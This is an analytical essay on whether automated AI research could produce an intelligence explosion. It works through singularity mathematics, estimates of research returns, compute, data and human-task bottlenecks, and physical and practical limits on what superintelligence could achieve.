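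Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. Suppose growth is proportional to A log A instead of to a power of A. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year, it reaches 16 after two years, then 256, then 65,536, because each year's value is the square of the last. This growth is super-exponential because the percentage growth rate rises every year, but A remains finite at every future date. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Growth could take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other.

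A singularity occurs if the times A spends at each level as it grows add up to a finite total. They do if growth is proportional to A raised to a power above 1, because the times then shrink quickly enough. If growth is proportional to A log A, they shrink too slowly, but Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make the total finite again. Super-exponential growth without a singularity is therefore possible in continuous equations, but it needs rather special conditions. Ord makes the more important point that AI development isn't continuous.

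### How long each generation takes

An AI model can't help build its successor until it has itself been designed, trained and tested. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after half a year. But if each generation takes a year and adds A² to A, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four years, about 3.3 million. In the continuous version, the improvements would have compounded infinitely many times before the first generation was finished.

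With a fixed generation time, no rule for the size of the gains can produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never take less than some minimum time. For a loop that runs in steps, Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
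- the level of A rises past every finite limit as the generations continue.

If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and if A has no upper limit, it passes every finite level before then. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations happen before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If A has an upper limit, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that limit.

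It isn't enough for the generations to keep getting shorter. If they lasted 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length would be infinite, because the sum of those numbers has no upper limit. Gains of those sizes, however, are large enough for the theorem.

Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A, but no singularity occurs. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet this produces a singularity. He concludes that singular growth has more to do with shortening the loop than with how much each generation achieves.

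The same pair also shows how little a singularity may matter in practice. Starting from 1, the process without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number after 25 months. The process with a singularity gains only about 69 in fifty years and reaches infinity around year 101, so anyone living through both would be much more alarmed by the first process.

### Solomonoff's series and a floor under it

The best-known argument for shrinking generations comes from Solomonoff's 1985 paper. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems take over the work of improving them. From then on, every doubling also doubles the speed of the designers, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in the series already described, which ends after four years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) calls this Solomonoff's law and notes that, if the argument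 is valid, Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, predicts its own breakdown through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

Solomonoff's own calculation instead assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and would halve every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The date of the infinity depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human profession at the starting price, the infinity came in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it took eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long because the growth came mostly from the falling price of computing.

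Solomonoff thought the infinity meant his equations would break down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. Even that may be too high, because he assumed that a fixed number of researchers could keep cutting costs by the same percentage every year, which amounts to setting β at zero. He admitted that past cost reductions had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that for technologies nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

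Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, because somebody still has to make and test the new chips. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes another 3. At month 48, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises sixteenfold each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The limit keeps the speed finite but doesn't make the pace manageable, since the computers would be over 500 million times as fast as at the start by the end of the tenth year.

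Training is the obvious candidate for such a floor in AI software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from training runs of about three months and finds that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it. If efficiency doubled, developers could train an equally good model in half the time. In the central estimate, the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of efficiency if retraining takes no time, and after every six if it takes time. The effect is larger when automation arrives suddenly and the first run lasts 100 days. Under one set of assumptions, software then reaches infinity after 16 months instead of 5.

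Neither calculation sets a minimum length for a run, so both still end in infinity. Seventeen halvings would reduce three months to about a minute, and each would require developers to spread the work over more chips at once. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten such loops indefinitely. Some loops can already take seconds, such as having a model rewrite the surrounding software that connects it to tools. But he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because they improve such a small part of the system. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades.

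Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar view from a model with a built-in delay. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. If a small gain in research capability leads to a larger further gain one development cycle later, the number is above 1 and the effect grows. For Jones's equation with AI labour, the number equals r. Extra chips or staff can speed up the growth, but not without limit if the cycle length is fixed, because the effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

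Burtsev adds that the feedback loop can span more than one company. Suppose that each gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Either laboratory alone would be below the threshold, but because they learn from each other, each gain leads to 1.1 more and progress at both accelerates.

### From explosion to plateau

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first people do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at their pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually the improvements run out and capability plateaus.

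The plateau could come long before any ultimate physical limit. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program that nobody has invented. Training data might lack information that people have never put into words, and the AI system that starts the process might have flaws that end its successors' progress early. So an explosion wouldn't necessarily produce a perfect reasoner, and different explosions could end at different levels.

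Acceleration would also stop well before progress did. In Burtsev's main example, capability x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and further progress gets harder in proportion to 2/(1 − x). If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at x = 0.6, so progress speeds up until that point and slows down afterwards. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and restart the acceleration.

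Ord thinks it could be dangerous if AI made research ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, even without a phase of super-exponential growth.

### What a measurement could show

A quantity can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. As its error rate falls from one task in a hundred to one in a thousand and finally to zero, this average rises to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 99 per cent to 100. He makes a similar point about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be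 unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

Other changes of scale, such as switching from chess odds to chess ratings, preserve the singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Researchers could therefore test for singular growth on either scale, but whether they find super-exponential growth might depend on which scale they pick.

Measuring the returns over a few years wouldn't settle the matter either. Imagine two AI programmes that both follow the r = 1.5 column of the table for their first ten doublings, which take 62 months. In one, the same returns continue, and the equation reaches infinity at month 75. In the other, λ then falls to 0.25 because the easy ways of dividing up the work are used up, and by month 75 its efficiency is about 16,000 times the starting level. Growth data from the first five years couldn't have shown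 which programme would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that elasticities can change, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may not last, though they would consider even a temporary one notable.

Another reason rising growth rates are weak evidence of a singularity is that they can keep rising forever without producing one. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year. It would never reach infinity if that pattern continued, but economists who assumed a fixed exponent would have to conclude that it would. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also want to know how the elasticity was changing, and how far and how quickly developers could shorten each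 generation. Outsiders mostly can't see this, so he suggests governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

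## Whether AI research meets the conditions

AI companies publish little about how quickly their methods improve or how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders estimate the strength of the feedback loop from papers, staff numbers and benchmark scores. Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

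### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the returns to research, r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they measured research effort by the number of papers in each subfield and compared its growth with the growth of efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts their central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1, which favours acceleration. But the 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1 and so excludes a slowdown.

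A count of language papers is a poor measure of research effort because it misses work from other fields that language models use, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, OpenAI's staff and compute since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while efficiency roughly tripled. Compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, and if it is given that weight, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. On those figures r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure also misses outside work, because OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies. If effort outside the leading companies grew more slowly than effort inside them, the true r would be higher.

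### Ten times as fast in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what the paper-based estimates would imply if AI systems took over all AI research. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the present pace. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so it takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, and the first nine take

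4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the series continued forever, it would add up to about 19 months. The equation gives a tenfold speed-up less than two months before it gives an infinite one, so the forecast deserves some caution because it is so close to the point where the equation must fail. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because economists usually assume a value below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 0.75 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months.

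The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, that neither compute nor data runs short, and that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. The last assumption is natural if better software needs less compute to run. But the estimates of r come from training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that this improvement is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

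The 17-month forecast is too slow because it starts from today's pace of research and leaves out the effect of a sudden increase in the number of researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, this capacity would amount to some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

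### More copies and wider abilities

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year students would then match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

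AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do slow everything else down. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to each kind of improvement are above 1.

Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45 and those for efficiency at 1.07. The efficiency figure is close to 1 because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. In 200,000 simulations that drew inputs from the published range of estimates, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases, and only the returns for efficiency fell short in another 37 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on ranges chosen to cover very noisy data.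 The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

This model measures the growth of research effort by staff numbers alone and leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments and training. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for the combined growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, the efficiency returns would drop from 1.07 to about 0.8. The original estimate can't settle the question, because it is so close to the threshold that changing what counts as research effort can move it to the other side.

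### How much a better model helps

Cunningham and colleagues approach the loop through the models themselves. They multiply three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent:

- algorithmic efficiency when research effort rises
- research effort when AI capabilities rise
- AI capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the elasticities is above 1. The analysis uses a value of 1 for the first elasticity because efficiency, the number of researchers and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides the efficiency figure. The analysis measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, doubling efficiency adds about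 4.5 points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale used.

The remaining elasticity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent or so more productive. Suppose efficiency doubles and the next model scores 4.5 points higher. If each point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, research effort nearly doubles, which is enough to double efficiency about once more in the same time as the last doubling. With a smaller gain per point, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

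One estimate of where AI research stands compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point was worth about 9 per cent. The loop therefore had a bit more than half the strength it needed. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the models would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

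Even 9 per cent is probably too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found much smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4 per cent a point. The engineers' answers also concern only their own work, and research needs compute too. One estimate puts human labour at roughly a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for the same share of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

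Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think that the return per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may not show this rise. If the first eight points had made engineers 1.25 times as productive and the next eight had multiplied that by 3.2, the total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the later points would have raised productivity by nearly 16 per cent.

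The threshold itself is uncertain. One recent estimate, which counts improvements to every stage of development, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate but still above the estimate from METR's survey. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seems more likely than not, but it depends heavily on numbers that only the companies could supply.

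### Whether the pace has doubled

If labour is only a third of research effort, engineers would have to work eight times as fast, not just four, to double the pace of AI progress. A company's survey of its own staff therefore can't show that AI has produced a sustained twofold acceleration, even if every answer is accurate.

METR's time horizon, one measure of AI capability, at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three since 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. This acceleration began before coding agents were in wide use, so AI's contribution to research can't explain its start. Companies were also using much more compute, and Tadepalli adopts an estimate that software accounts for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons. To show that the loop caused an acceleration, researchers would have to separate its effect from the effects of extra chips, extra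 staff and new methods that people had found.

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about a larger change, a tripling of the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency. The median estimate of the chance of this happening was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters.

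### Compute for experiments

A million AI researchers without chips could not run experiments and would have to choose between ideas by argument. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. When chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys many more chips per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions hardly changes its mix. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared wages, chip prices, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

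Their first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by one per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, so acceleration would again depend on r.

Counting experiments instead of raw compute reversed the result. If researchers have to test ideas in models close to the largest ones, each test needs more compute as those models grow. On this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient training would not help either, because it improves a company's experiments but also raises the standard of the frontier model that those experiments have to match.

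Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about research compute, the most important quantity here.

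Ho and Whitfill also consider a case between easy substitution and fixed proportions. If compute contributes two-thirds of research effort, doubling labour with no new chips multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. This cuts the effective returns to a third of the original r. All their central estimates drop below 1, and even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

A limit on compute could still allow a large acceleration before it stopped one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes what follows from one standard formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With compute K and labour L equally important at the start, the formula is

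research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, so each limits what the other can achieve. If K is fixed at 1 and L grows without limit, research effort approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32, close to the figure of about 30 that Davidson gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With ρ = −1 it is only 2. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about twelve days. Whether compute prevents an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how strong the complementarity is, which nobody has measured well.

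Researchers may also need fewer large experiments than Whitfill and Wu's second model implies. They can already predict some properties of large AI models from very small ones, and better predictions would save compute. But this works only for improvements whose benefits can be measured at small scale.

### Improvements that need large models

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some innovations look modest in small models and become valuable only in large ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper estimates efficiency growth at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large efficiency gains when compute is plentiful but relatively small ones when it is scarce. Limits on compute could therefore slow software progress too.

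Ho and colleagues allowed for such an effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found it negligible. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the progress that earlier work credited to software needed ever larger training runs, and the estimates of r are too high for a period when compute is not growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme equation, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. Automated researchers might improve algorithms enormously and still lack the training compute to benefit from them.

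They also explain why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept buying chips and wanted ways to use them. If chips were scarce, an AI system might look for methods that suit small training runs, as some university laboratories do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, adds that when progress depends on scale, better methods can yield a larger gain at a larger fixed compute budget. A company with a vast number of chips might therefore gain a great deal before it reached the limit, while a smaller competitor with the same ideas gained little.

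### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text will not grow fast enough to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. Training on mathematics and programming partly avoids these problems, since a computer can check the model's own attempts. AI research offers similar feedback, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is often slower, since a result may depend on cells that take weeks to grow.

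Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may also come from better data. Filtering poor text out of a training set probably helps a lot the first time and less after that. If most past gains were of this kind, they are weak evidence of how many more remain. But data for later stages of training, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, are easier to keep producing, and AI systems could help design them.

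Training time conflicts more directly with the tenfold forecast. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, or six times during a three-month training run. The finished model would include none of these gains unless developers could add them during the run. Developers can train an existing model further or shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

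### Work that people still have to do

Suppose an AI project takes 100 days, and machines could do all of the work except ten days' worth that only people can do. The steps depend on each other, so people can't do their part while the machines are busy. The table shows what happens as the machines get faster.

| Speed of the machines | Machine work | Human work | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
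|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | none |
| 10 times | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 0.9 days | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 0 days | 10 days | 10 days | 10 times |

Speeding up the automated work a hundredfold instead of tenfold less than doubles the overall gain. Automating half of the remaining human work would raise the limit on that gain from ten times to twenty. At that stage, further gains depend mainly on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on research in general depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

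Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks behind METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. If AI systems can do every task up to a certain length, and research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. A human share of 10 per cent would fall to 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two, and the limit in the example would rise from 10 times to about 25 and then 62. This is why Tadepalli's returns for capability are so high.

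The limit is also higher if researchers can partly make up for slow progress on one task by doing more of another. At Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution, a 10 per cent human share would limit research to about 370 times its original output instead of ten times. Reaching that limit would take unlimited AI labour on all the other tasks.

But length is only one thing that makes a task hard to automate. Deciding whether a strange result is a mistake or a discovery may take a researcher an hour, and a system that can write software for a week without help might still do it badly. METR's tasks also have scores, whereas much of research is choosing what to try when nobody knows the right answer. If people still have to make these judgments while the time horizon keeps rising, Tadepalli's estimate of the shrinking human share is too optimistic.

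### Progress on what computers can check

AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check whether they have succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that progress is more likely to accelerate at first in narrow abilities, such as optimising code, than in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, as Chalmers's argument about the ability G implied.

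Even within AI research, progress might come in spurts. Suppose that training uses 100 units of compute, split evenly between a process that AI can optimise and one that it can't. Making the first process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5 units, which is slightly less than a twofold gain. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed, no matter how capable the system that rewrites it is.

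METR found signs of this in an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. This suggests that early success is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, although the agents' results come from a single run and newer systems may do better.

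A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. AI systems working only on benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new skill from a handful of examples, which would help in almost every field. They might instead discover many small tricks that help only with the benchmarks. The returns measured so far are not enough to distinguish these cases, because they measure how quickly training became more efficient and not what the resulting models can do elsewhere.

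### When hardware and money join the loop

Most of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI could also help engineers design chips, and the income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects. Automated research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

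In one simulation, AI systems take over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't show how long that automation would take.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, too, adding the economic loops makes the threshold easier to reach. If each point on the index is worth 9 per cent more research, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach the threshold. Nobody knows whether they do, because the calculation needs five further elasticities, including the effect of AI capabilities on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence. In a survey of over 5,000 executives,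 nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

These loops are slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take years to build and people living nearby can block them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

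## What is physically possible, and what intelligence could add

Suppose AI research does speed itself up and produces superintelligence. On one hopeful view, machines and humans together could then achieve whatever physics allows. Anyone who holds this view has to accept three claims:

1. Given the right knowledge, it is possible to achieve anything that the laws of nature don't forbid.
2. Machine intelligence would supply that knowledge quickly.
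3. The machines would need people to collaborate with them.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, machines might supply the knowledge within ten years without any help, or they might need people's help and still take centuries.

### Whatever the laws of nature don't forbid

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no law forbade a transformation, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Scientists call that kind of regularity a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

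The argument doesn't show that anyone can get the knowledge. Suppose a file is encrypted with a key of 256 binary digits. No law of nature stops a person from typing the right digits, and the key is the only knowledge she needs. But if the cipher has no flaw, she has to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average. A quantum computer could use a better search method, but at the same speed it would still take about ten trillion years. Better ideas can therefore shorten a search enormously without making it practical.

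Deutsch could reply that opening the file is achievable, even though finding its key within a lifetime is not. That reply is consistent, but it means we can't use his principle to determine which knowledge is within reach.

Even complete knowledge may not be enough to build something soon. If engineers in 1900 had received full plans for a modern chip factory, they would have lacked the lasers, the ultra-pure silicon and the machines for making either, and might have needed decades to develop them. "Possible" can mean that physics permits something, that people could make it starting from what they have, or that they could make it by a certain date. People may also choose not to make something they know how to make. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound until 2003, and no airline has offered such a flight since, although engineers still know how to build the aircraft.

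The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He accepts that this could be false. Some technology might be too difficult to develop no matter how long people tried, or people might never develop it even though they could.

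The conjecture covers basic capabilities such as cheap space travel, so the end of Concorde doesn't refute it. It has no deadline, which makes it more plausible, because a technology that one generation rejects may appeal to a later one. But without a deadline, it can't support a forecast for this century. It also doesn't specify who will obtain the capabilities, so it would come true even if machines obtained them all after people had died out.

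### Limits on computing and communication

Physics does set some limits that no amount of intelligence could remove. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 27 °C, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The comparison is rough because an operation handles many bits, but even if each operation erased a thousand of them, the chip would still use about 240,000 times the minimum. Computers might even use less than the minimum per operation, since it applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle run without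 erasing much.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much more remote limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the most energy that a kilogram of matter can supply is given by E = mc². The maximum is therefore

2mc²/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is more than 10³⁵ times the speed of the H100. But a one-litre computer running at Lloyd's limit would turn its whole mass into energy and reach nearly 600 million degrees. It is an extreme example of something that physics permits and that nobody has any idea how to build.

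Information cannot travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Sending a question to Mars and getting an answer takes at least six minutes, and about 45 when the planets are farthest apart. For a machine that thought a million times as fast as a person, a six-minute wait would be like eleven years for a person.

Today's machines are so far below these limits that physics is unlikely to stop progress soon, though progress could level off much earlier for the other reasons Ord gives.

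### A century of progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in fifty to a hundred, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He argues this partly because a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and people could often have made them earlier. For example, biologists knew about the repeated DNA sequences called CRISPR from the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn the bacterial defence system they belong to into a tool for editing genes.

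Amodei also lists the things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow only so fast, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. A brilliant particle physicist can't choose between theories if no accelerator can test them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and unwillingness to change.
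- Physical laws are absolute.

He expects these limits to matter most at first. He thinks intelligent machines would later find ways around most of them, for example by experimenting on cells in a dish instead of on animals, but they couldn't get around the laws of physics.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought extend the forecast to technology in general, arguing that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI labour is comparable to human labour, the combined total would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

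This is a good argument that thinking will become abundant. But progress also needs experiments and construction, and fitting a century of progress into a decade requires the whole process to run ten times as fast. As with bottlenecks inside AI research, that is impossible if more than a tenth of the time now goes on steps that can't be shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore requires the physical steps to speed up as well.

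Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. But they allow that even machines better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and new supply chains for specialised materials take time.

### One drug from design to approval

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage of developing a drug. The table shows what would happen if the design work took no time.

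| Stage | Typical time | With instant design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining the molecule | 4.5 years | none |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase II trial, for signs that the drug works | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase III trial, on many more patients | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
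| Total | 13.5 years | 9 years |

The drug would reach patients 1.5 times as fast. For it to arrive ten times as fast, the whole process would have to take about 16 months, less than the Phase I trial alone.

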